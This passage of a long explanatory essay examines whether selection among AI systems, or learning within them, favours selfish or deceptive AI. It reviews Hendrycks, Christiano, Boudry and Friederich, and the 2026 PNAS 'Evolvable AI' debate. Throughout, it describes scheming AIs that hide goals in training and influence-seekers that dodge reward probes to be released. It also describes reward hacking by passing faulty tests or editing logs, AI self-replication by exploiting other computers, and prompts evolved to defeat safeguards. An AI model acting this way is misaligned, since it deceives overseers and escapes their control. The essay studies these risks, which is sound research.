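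The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments where evolutionary biology and economics would use a formal model. Cowen wanted a model in which people reproduce and recommend AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The model would also allow for contracts that reward AIs for good work, like those between employers and staff. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since they don't all look for ruthless employees.

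Harris's model partly meets this request, because in it humans control which AIs reproduce. But human choice doesn't ensure honest AI if deceiving evaluators increases an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, because selection then favours deception as well as ability.

The objection also applies only to the people who choose the assistants. An assistant that backdates an invoice may be very helpful to the accountant who asked for it but harm a tax office or a lender. Customers could keep selecting assistants that treat them well and still make the AI population worse for everyone else. The helpfulness objection makes it harder to infer hostile motives from selfish effects, but it doesn't show that competition favours the public interest.

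### Other evolutionary arguments

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, applied Darwin's theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. He suggested that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. His example was the watch, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

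Butler's argument holds even if existing machines never change. A watch doesn't learn to be a better watch, and people supply the new designs that the argument needs. Butler expected machines to depend on people for their reproduction for the foreseeable future, but still concluded that they would come to rule. He thought they would be free of greed and jealousy and would treat people as well as people treat horses and dogs, so he did not expect them to be selfish in the everyday sense. Even so, he called for every machine to be destroyed. His letter shows that an evolutionary argument for humans losing control need not assume that machines become ruthless.

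Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would emerge within 50 to 100 years. They noted that random changes to the computer viruses of their day were almost always destructive. Hintze later found the same with genomes made of code. Farmer and Belin expected faster progress from deliberate redesign, first by people with commercial aims and later by the organisms themselves. They called this "Lamarckian" evolution, and their example was a giraffe that realises a longer neck would be useful and engineers its offspring to have one, rather than stretching its own neck as Lamarck's giraffe does.

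This argument does not require the parent to change, so it still applies to frozen AIs if they can design new ones. A freeze would rule out the "self-modifying" tools that Farmer and Belin also foresaw. They did not firmly predict what values the new organisms would have. They thought the organisms might be cold and malevolent or wiser than humans, depending on the forces that shaped them, and they worried most about military uses. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for current AI, using "Darwinian" for selection among existing models or agents and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later ones inherit.

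In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano places the variation inside training. He describes training as a search through a huge number of possible policies, or ways of deciding what to do, that keeps and refines those that score well. Some policies might seek influence for its own sake, and these would also score well because a good score is a way to gain influence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likewise treats gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

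Christiano doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies, but he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, far more than would match what its developers intended. On the other hand, training changes successful policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before a policy is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence.

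Freezing deployed systems would come too late, because the search happens before release. Christiano expects influence-seekers to be useful and look harmless while that serves them. If society became too dependent on automation to recover from a widespread failure, influence-seekers would have less reason to keep cooperating, and their behavior could change abruptly even if their aims stayed the same. He says the same concern applies to a whole economy of interacting agents, where engineers search by redesigning what doesn't work.

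The table compares what each argument needs.

| Argument | Source of variation | Means of inheritance | Is change within a system required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks: selfish systems gain share | Rival developers, and limits that users set at the start | Exact copying | No |
| Hendrycks: AI drifts far from its design | New models from developers or AIs, and self-modification | Copying, imitation, and reuse of data and designs | No, successors are enough |
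| Hendrycks: selfishness grows after release | One agent's learning | The agent keeps what it has learned | Yes |
| Hendrycks: values converge on fitness | AIs that edit their own code | Copying of the edited code | Yes as stated, though developers could train successors with the same values |
| Butler | Successive human designs | New machines that follow older patterns | No |
| Farmer and Belin | Redesign by people, later by the organisms | Offspring receive the redesigned genome | No, if the redesign applies only to offspring |
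| Christiano | Search through policies in training, or redesign by engineers | Training refines successful policies, or engineers build on them | No |

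## Whether humans breed AI or open competition selects it

Hendrycks treats selection by nature and selection by people as one process. The Lewontin conditions do not distinguish them, and neither does the Price equation, which measures only how fast each system's use grew. A breeder who keeps the gentlest puppies and a winter that kills the puppies with the thinnest coats both meet the conditions, but they produce different dogs. Since 2024, philosophers and biologists have argued over whether AI development resembles breeding or natural selection, and in 2026 the debate appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

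### Degrees of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the Lewontin conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. The conditions are only a minimum, they argue, and populations that meet them differ greatly in other ways. To compare these populations, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose strict version of the conditions Hendrycks adopts.

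Godfrey-Smith places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely it resembles a textbook case of evolution. In a textbook case, variation is plentiful, and copying is accurate but not perfect. Small changes in an organism usually make small differences to its fitness, and its success depends more on its own features than on luck. It reproduces through specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm. Many populations fit only part of this description. Empires grow and shrink but do not clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses multiply without varying.

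Boudry and Friederich place AI far from the textbook case on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but designers introduce many changes on purpose |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including redesigns from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and older systems, especially when developers publish their work |
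| Direction | None | People predict the effects of changes and choose what to keep |

They argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow freely from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. This holds for competition between lineages, because a system gains little from a good feature that every rival soon copies. But borrowing can spread the feature itself faster. If a looser instruction won customers for one company and the others adopted it, the values of the whole AI population would shift even if no company gained market share.

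Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to whether people direct the process. People can influence both which variants are produced and which are kept, and the second matters more. Even if every change to an AI were random, the people choosing which versions to keep would largely determine where the process led.

### Breeding for docility

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI developed it, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

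Breeders can select for traits that would be useless or fatal in the wild. They have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. This ruthless selection favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks relies on two senses of "natural selection". He uses the broad sense to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his conclusions about selfishness hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

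They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Their argument concerns selection among fixed systems and the choice of successors, so it does not rule out change within a system. A breeder decides which dogs have puppies but not what each dog learns from its owner. Likewise, an accounting assistant whose notes had made it lax would still count as domesticated as long as people decided whether to copy it.

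An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. For the explanation to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it leaves open whether training could produce a selfish system in some other way, as Christiano fears. Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule out other catastrophes involving deceptive AI.

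Boudry and Friederich also accept Hendrycks's conclusion under certain conditions. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own "go feral", and AI systems would do the same if they began copying themselves without supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selfish and domineering systems would be likely to emerge. A sufficiently intelligent AI might instead plan its own evolution, which Boudry and Friederich would not call blind. They seem right about that, but people would have lost control in either case.

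### Safety as a selling point

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to override any preference people have for safe AI. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers and face lawsuits. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

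Boudry and Friederich consider two reasons why AI might be different. AI has so many uses that regulators may struggle to foresee how it will fail, whereas a nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few known dangers, such as a loss of coolant. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich respond that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. The results were not always safe, and new potato varieties were often poisonous, but the two writers see no reason why such ignorance would favour selfishness.

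A more important difference is who suffers when the product fails. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose safe airlines, but a backdated invoice mostly harms people other than the buyer of the AI. Competition among airlines is therefore weak evidence of what AI buyers will favour in such cases. Liability laws could make buyers or developers pay for that harm, and Boudry and Friederich count such laws among the pressures that made older technologies safer.

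### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published a more worried account, *Evolvable AI*, in PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may emerge soon, and they distinguish two forms its evolution could take. In the *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria and control which systems get copied. In the *ecosystem scenario*, open competition that no one controls determines which systems spread and survive.

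Much of the evidence for the breeder scenario comes from ordinary AI research. Developers can generate many versions of a prompt, test them, keep the best and vary those again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions two systems that do this, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt. It adds that researchers have used similar methods to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. People control both kinds of search, so they can use breeding to produce harmful results on purpose.

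The ecosystem scenario has precedents in small computer worlds such as Tierra, in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve among the programs without human direction, followed by parasites of the parasites. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and deception even in very simple systems. These worlds provide strong evidence about what unsupervised competition can produce, but little about how likely AI is to escape supervision, because researchers ran them in isolation.

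Boudry accepts the distinction between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he likens the first to domestication and the second to blind evolution. He disagrees with the PNAS paper about how safe breeding makes AI and how close AI is to leaving breeders' control.

### Many selectors

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can easily copy and modify them, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

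Boudry replies that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops through separate choices, often unintentionally. He also thinks a single selfish type is less likely to take over when many people do the selecting, because they want different things, just as different breeders produced different kinds of dog.

That prediction depends on how much selectors want the same things. Dog owners wanted animals for herding, hunting and company, and these uses favour different bodies and temperaments. Buyers also use AI for many purposes, but most want an assistant that finishes the job, and many would find a refusal annoying. If so, thousands of independent choices could favour the same traits.

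Breeders can also select for a trait without intending to. Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder has a goal, from "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the individuals they like best. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, says biologists have long recognised that domestication involves both deliberate selection and unintended effects. The accounting firm's customers were unconscious breeders in Darwin's sense, because they wanted their invoices done and together made the AI population less honest without meaning to.

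This objection applies to selection among fixed systems, so it doesn't require any deployed system to learn. If users also modify the published weights, they create successors, which give selection more systems to act on.

### Selection after release

Even if a company breeds its models for docility, later selection could bring back traits that the company had bred out. Müller and colleagues point out that online platforms may favour systems that hold users' attention or evade filters, and attackers may favour systems that are good at attacking. Markets can also reward releasing a product quickly over making it safe.

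Boudry agrees that this could happen but denies that it would be blind evolution. He compares attention-seeking AI to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit, and he sees no need to describe the cigarettes as selfish.

His comparison supports the practical worry in the PNAS paper, since human control did not stop cigarettes from killing people on a vast scale. It also shows why the cause matters. A regulator can fine a platform that chooses the most addictive assistant, or change what the platform earns from attention, but may have no one to fine if assistants spread without anyone choosing them.

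The mechanism could again be selection among fixed systems, with each buyer picking a different model from the same catalogue. If a platform instead trained a model further to hold users' attention, it would be making a successor or changing the existing system.

### Ability and control

One objection is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because they are cleverer. Each successful round of selection therefore narrows the advantage that control depends on. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, makes this point in a figure caption. It contrasts AI with farm animals, which breeders selected for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction.

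The contrast with animals is overstated, because breeders did select dogs for tameness, which makes them easier to control. Boudry replies that developers have improved chess programs for decades until no human can beat them, yet the programs are no harder to switch off. He argues that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence and would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

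However, a chess program can act only by choosing moves, so greater skill gives it no means of resisting its owner. An agent that writes code and manages accounts could use the skills it needs for its work to get around a restriction. It might do so to finish a task, without any desire to dominate.

The Price equation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose each system has a score from 0 to 1 for ability and another for controllability, meaning how reliably people can correct it or shut it down. Suppose also that fitness rises by *a* for each unit of ability and by *b* for each unit of controllability. If no individual system changes, then:

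> change in mean controllability = (a × Cov(ability, controllability) + b × Var(controllability)) / mean w

Var is the variance, a measure of how much systems differ. Among chess programs, the covariance between ability and controllability is roughly zero, so selecting for ability has little effect on controllability. Müller and colleagues expect the covariance to be negative for evolvable AI, meaning that more capable systems would tend to be harder to control. If the covariance were −0.02 and the variance of controllability were 0.04, mean controllability would fall whenever selectors gave controllability less than half the weight they gave ability.

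In practice, people can select only for behaviour they observe. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) call such evaluation "phenotypic", because it examines what a system does instead of how it works inside, and they warn that it can miss rare but catastrophic failures. In the formula, the covariance between test scores and true controllability then replaces the variance. If that covariance were only 0.01, selectors would have to give the tests twice as much weight as ability just to keep controllability constant.

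Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that all breeding was phenotypic (based on observable traits) until recently. But a breeder who misjudges a dog usually learns of the mistake from that one dog, whereas a developer may release a model to millions of people at once. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

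This objection depends mainly on successors, because new models supply the added ability. No deployed system has to learn anything.

### Deception without a stake

Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in PNAS in 2026, and the PNAS authors replied on July 2. They argue that deceptive systems make it harder for selectors to tell which ones are safe. They also write that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people that it could use to gain further abilities, including replication.

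Boudry considers "deception" the wrong word. A moth need not understand its wing pattern, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools predators. He says a deployed language model is different because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, the model imitates deceptive people in its training text, much as it can imitate someone in love. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that language models take their goals from users' prompts and lack the drives that natural selection gave living things.

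Whether imitation should be called "deception" is mostly a question about the word. Boudry's claim about future copies is empirical, and it seems too strong. As Hendrycks pointed out, an AI can gain from merely appearing useful, so a false but pleasing answer can help a model spread. Boudry argued in his earlier essay that deceptive behaviour lowers fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. That argument depends on deception affecting which versions survive. It remains unclear whether developers catch deception often enough to outweigh the advantage it brings when they miss it.

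### How close AI is to going feral

In a commentary quoted by Müller and colleagues, Boudry calls their assessment of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". He grants that AI agents will probably replicate in the wild at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, but he sees no blind selection now. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents rewrite their own code, selects among those agents using tests that people chose.

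The authors reply that AI systems have already replicated without being explicitly prompted, and that some have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Such copying still weakens Boudry's position, because his criterion for domestication is human control of reproduction, and these systems could reproduce without it. But evolution requires more than copying. Unless the copies also meet the Lewontin conditions, they resemble the computer viruses that Boudry and Friederich consider marginal cases of natural selection.

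The PNAS paper also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 had a long evolutionary history in wild animals, whereas people have bred AI throughout its existence. The authors replied that they meant people had known the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Their reply clarifies the analogy but adds no evidence about how soon AI might evolve on its own.

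Training or deliberate design can give an AI the ability to escape and copy itself, so the danger may begin before any natural selection among the copies. A few generations of selection might not produce the drives seen in animals, but the copies could still do harm if the original system was already harmful.

### When copies inherit what their parents learned

A sheepdog's puppies do not inherit its training, because the dog learns with its brain and reproduces with separate cells. AI has no such barrier. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. For example, anyone who copies an assistant along with its notes also copies what it has learned.

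Suppose ten offices run the same assistant, each copy with its own notes and a rule-keeping score of 0.9. The notes in one office gradually become less strict, and that assistant's score falls to 0.5. This change within one system lowers the average by 0.04, to 0.86. The company then opens ten more offices and gives each a copy of that assistant and its notes, because it works quickly. The average falls to 0.68, although no assistant has changed further.

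Selection accounts for this second fall of 0.18, but the fall could not have occurred without the learning. Without the copying, one office's bad habits would have stayed in that office. Inherited learning therefore combines the two routes and makes the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring. A dog breeder can ignore most of what a dog has learned when deciding whether to breed from it, but someone who copies an AI with its memory also has to check what it has picked up since the last test.

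Changes to an agent's notes are also a more plausible source of variation among self-copying agents than random errors in code, which usually break a program. An altered note rarely stops an agent from running, so the agent's copies could differ in behaviour and still work.

### Arguments about the word "natural"

Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether breeding counts as natural selection a "merely verbal dispute", and several later disagreements are also verbal. When customers move from the strict accounting model to the lax one, refusals fall from 80 to 55 in 100. Hendrycks could describe this same shift as natural selection, Boudry as breeding by many people, and Müller and colleagues as ecology. Such cases also don't fit neatly into either the breeder or the ecosystem scenario, because each customer makes a deliberate choice but nobody controls the total.

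The choice between "natural selection" and "domestication" matters when someone uses the term to predict what AI will be like. Blind selection in Tierra produced parasites, so calling a software market "natural selection" may suggest that it will produce them too. Boudry and Friederich are right to reject that inference, but it would be equally wrong to call the market "domestication" and infer that it will produce docile AI. Either prediction requires evidence about what buyers reward and what they fail to notice.

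Even if everyone used the same words, they could still disagree about whether abler systems are harder to control, whether buyers' preferences push in one direction, and whether self-copying agents can pass on useful differences. Researchers could measure all of these. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the system of agents around a model as well as the model itself.

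Disagreement over how to act before such measurements exist is about values as well as facts. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

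## Whether learning is itself selection inside one system

So far, selection has meant that people or markets keep some AI systems and drop others. Training can look like the same process on a smaller scale, because it strengthens some patterns inside a network and weakens others according to how well they score. Christiano described training this way, as a search among policies. If learning is selection among such patterns, then selection among systems and change within a system might be the same process.

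Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals. *Behavioral selection in structured populations* (Borgstede, 2024) reviews the main positions. Skinner thought that natural selection and learning from reward were instances of one causal principle, "selection by consequences". McDowell treats them as a single process that repeats at different scales. Burgos considers the analogy misleading, because natural selection shaped the mechanisms of learning.

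### One equation for both

An analyst can apply the Price equation again inside a single member of a population, as with the shared note files. Borgstede does this with an animal's episodes of behaviour, such as a bird's visits to different feeding places. The equation then splits change within the bird into selection among those visits and a remainder.

This creates a difficulty, because only the whole bird reproduces and dies, so its individual behaviours have no fitness of their own. Borgstede therefore replaces fitness with an event that predicts it, such as finding food, and the bird's behaviour shifts towards whatever tends to accompany that event.

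In AI training, reward is the substitute, and the developer chooses it. Selection inside a system can therefore work against selection among systems. For example, a developer might make an accounting assistant stricter by rewarding it for refusing to backdate invoices, and then lose customers to a laxer rival.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the mathematical link to the methods that train neural networks:

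> change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, or how much performance changes as the trait changes. The metric sets how far a given force moves the trait, and the bias includes momentum from earlier steps. In a population under selection, the metric is the trait's variance. Suppose many versions of a model are in use, their rule-keeping scores have a variance of 0.04, and relative fitness falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of rule-keeping. Selection then lowers the mean score by 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02. If training instead moves a single model's score by 0.04 times the same slope, that score also falls by 0.02.

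The numbers match, but in the population the strict versions still exist and customers could return to them, whereas the single model never had rivals. Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, so applying it to a network can't show that the network contains competing variants. Gardner defines selection as change in the frequencies of things and adds that not every covariance counts as selection. Anyone who calls learning "selection" therefore has to identify what becomes more or less common inside the network.

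### Patterns that cause their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that selection acts on "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions, often only in certain contexts. For example, a robot's network might contain a pattern that makes it reach for litter when litter is near the centre of its view.

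A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. Researchers could in principle estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of different actions change. A pattern is "selected" when it gains influence. For example, in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to rewards for its actions, a reward for picking up litter strengthens the circuits that led to that action.

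Some patterns favour whichever actions they predict will bring about a result, X. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a pattern a "motivation", or an "X-seeker". The term only describes how the AI's inputs lead to its outputs, and X can be as minor as closing a bracket in a line of code.

To work out which motivations will gain influence, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its program passes and on a score from another AI model. In simplified form:

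> actions → tests passed and model's score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

To use the graph, an analyst finds X on it and asks whether pursuing X would also increase the pattern's influence after release. It would if X is a cause of that influence, as reward is. It could also do so if X is a consequence of that influence, such as a world with more paperclips years later. The AI may be able to make those paperclips only if it is released with the pattern intact, so a pattern that plans well for paperclips will also earn high reward in training.

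The outcome a pattern aims for can also share a cause with the pattern's selection. Suppose the training software copies each reward into a log file. Passing tests raises both the reward and the logged number, so training reinforces a pattern that aims for a high logged number, as long as passing tests is the best way to get one. If the AI can edit the log directly, the pattern may lead it to do that instead, and the pattern then gains no influence because editing the log doesn't raise the reward.

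Mallen and Shlegeris identify three classes of motivation that earn the highest possible reward in this example. Suppose one of the tests contains a mistake, so that only a faulty program can pass it. AIs from all three classes would write the faulty program, but for different reasons.

| Class | Why the AI writes the faulty program | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake | Keeps doing whatever would score well |
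| Schemer | A high score helps it get released, which serves a goal such as making paperclips | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Mixture (an "optimal kludge") | It has a habit of passing any test it meets, and other habits for other situations | Depends on the habits, and may resemble its behaviour in training |

High scores in training therefore don't show which class an AI belongs to. A schemer is like the Volkswagen cars in Hendrycks's comparison, because its good behaviour in training hides a goal it already has.

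If a test is flawed, an AI that did what its developer intended would write the correct program and lose reward, so the test selects against the intended motivation. The developer could fix the test, or it could tell the AI during training to pass the tests by any means, so that following instructions also earned full reward. Researchers call the second method "inoculation prompting".

Selection among whole models can then change which of these motivations survive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes AIs that pursue reward from those that pursue influence after release, even if that means getting less reward. If developers honestly offered a high reward for bad behaviour, a reward-seeker would accept and expose itself, while an influence-seeker would decline so that it would be released. Developers who discarded every checkpoint that accepted could be left with the influence-seekers.

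### Starting tendencies and reflection

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce perfectly fit motivations, because the AI's starting tendencies matter too. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways to cheat that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Similarly, an AI penalised early in training for a crude cheat may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

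Other starting tendencies favour different classes. Schemers are more likely because a vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, but reward-seekers have the advantage of not needing to work out how reward serves some later goal. The model doesn't include weights for these considerations, so it is better for explaining why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good motives than for predicting which motives an AI will have.

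The model also omits reflection, in which an AI reasons about its own aims and may revise them. Mallen has since said that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. This omission is a serious problem for reducing learning to selection, because an AI could reason its way to an aim that no reward had ever favoured. Its values would then have changed without any selection among existing patterns.

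### Influence at a given time

In the basic model, training ends at release. When a reader asked about AIs that keep learning in use, the reply was to pick a time during deployment and ask how much influence a pattern has at that point. The graph should include all the causes of that influence up to then. A pattern that dominates an accounting assistant's decisions in January might have little influence by December.

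Stored text can also change which patterns matter. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), an AI's motivations at the start of deployment may not last. One running copy might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and then spread the goal through memory files or shared code. This would have to happen only once. An ambitious long-term goal also gives a copy a reason to recruit others, which a desire for immediate reward usually does not.

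Redwood Research acknowledges that the argument is speculative but cites a small precedent. For a time, the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood Research attributes to a character trait that arose by chance and spread from text to text. On this account, selection acted on pieces of text, and the copies of Grok that read them changed their behaviour, neither of which required changing Grok's weights.

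### Characters learned before post-training

Another proposal is that selection acts on whole characters. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a network to imitate many characters and leaves it with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example then counts as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's reply and reducing the weight of the rest.

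This is Bayesian updating, which Frank includes among the processes that share the mathematics of selection. Suppose a network starts with 90% of its weight on a scrupulous Assistant and 10% on a dishonest one, and a training example then shows the Assistant backdating an invoice. If the scrupulous character would do this 2% of the time and the dishonest one 50% of the time, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 × 0.02 to 0.1 × 0.5. The dishonest character's share rises from 10% to about 74%. A product with 10% of a market would gain the same share if its fitness were 25 times its rival's. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

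The persona model explains why narrow training can have broad effects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. The persona model also explains inoculation prompting. If the user had asked for a backdated invoice as a sample for a fraud-awareness course, both characters might have supplied one equally often, and the weights would then have stayed at 90% and 10%.

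Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This suggests that the narrow training drew on a kind of character the network already represented.

A strict version of the persona model would allow no new characters, since a character that starts with zero weight stays at zero. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. One study they cite found features that existed only after post-training, though these made up less than 1% of the total. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could create goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character,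 although they did not find the persona model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more sceptical, calling persona theory an incomplete account of present and future AI.

Selection among characters can produce a trait that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. The system would then deceive its users, though Bob would be telling the truth and neither character would have changed.

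### What remains of the distinction

These theories show that change within a system can involve selection among its parts. Such change still differs from selection among unchanging systems in what becomes more or less common, where new variants come from and who could observe the change.

| What gains or loses ground | Main source of new variants | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in a network | Further training | A developer with access to the weights, though only partly |
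| Characters a network can play | Mostly pre-training | Anyone who tests behaviour, but only indirectly |
| Notes in memory | New sessions and edits | Anyone who can read the notes |
| Whole systems | New releases | Anyone with usage figures |

A system that loses its customers remains intact and its developer can offer it again, whereas a pattern that loses influence in training may disappear unless the developer has kept an earlier checkpoint. Patterns are also harder to count than systems. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest defining a pattern by the change to the network that would remove it, but admit that this definition may not pick out anything meaningful.

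Selection among a closed set of frozen systems can't produce values outside the range the set already contains, but further training can create new patterns. A change of character falls between these two cases because text alone can cause it while the weights stay fixed. For example, a user can fill a prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests. Freezing the weights therefore limits which characters a system can play, but doesn't determine which of them will appear in a given conversation.

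Changes inside a system can also affect selection among systems, depending on what people copy. Copying an assistant with its notes spreads what it has learned, as in the ten-office example. Frank also considers learning that individuals don't pass on. A company that copies its most successful assistants without their notes still favours assistants that learn well.

Suppose a developer trains its accounting assistant every night on that day's customer ratings. Customers dislike refusals, so training strengthens the assistant's pattern of complying with improper requests relative to its pattern of refusing them. This is selection among patterns, but at the level of the whole assistant it is learning, so it belongs in the second term of a Price equation whose units are whole systems. If the laxer assistant then attracts customers from a stricter rival, that is selection among systems and belongs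 in the first term. Someone looking only at usage figures would see the customers move but not the nightly training that caused it.

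## Models of how fast each route moves

When a developer retrains its assistant every night while customers switch to it from a rival, the values of deployed AI shift by both routes at once. The Price equation can divide the shift between the two routes after it has happened. Predicting which route will be faster requires assumptions about how systems learn and how success leads to copying. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT make such assumptions and derive a speed for each route.

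### Growth and regret

In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions, a or b. In every generation the environment rewards one of them, and it is the same one for everybody. Individuals who chose it leave m offspring each, and the rest leave none. The environment rewards a with probability p. A lineage's inherited behaviour, f, is the probability that a member chooses a. A large lineage therefore grows by the factor mf when the environment rewards a, and by m(1 − f) when it rewards b. On a logarithmic scale, its average growth is:

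> growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose members all choose a dies out the first time the environment rewards b, so the fastest long-run growth comes from dividing members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Lo and Zhao call the growth that any other behaviour loses "growth regret":

> regret = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

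This formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, regret is about 0.081, and the lineage falls about 8% further behind an optimal one each generation. For small errors, doubling the gap between f and p roughly quadruples the regret.

"Optimal" here refers only to growth. If a market rewarded assistants for backdating invoices 60% of the time, the optimal lineage would backdate 60% of the time, even if that caused harm.

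### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao change the environment once and permanently, which moves p to a new value. A small share of the population already has the new optimal behaviour, and the rest has the old one. The three mechanisms differ in what can happen to the old lineage.

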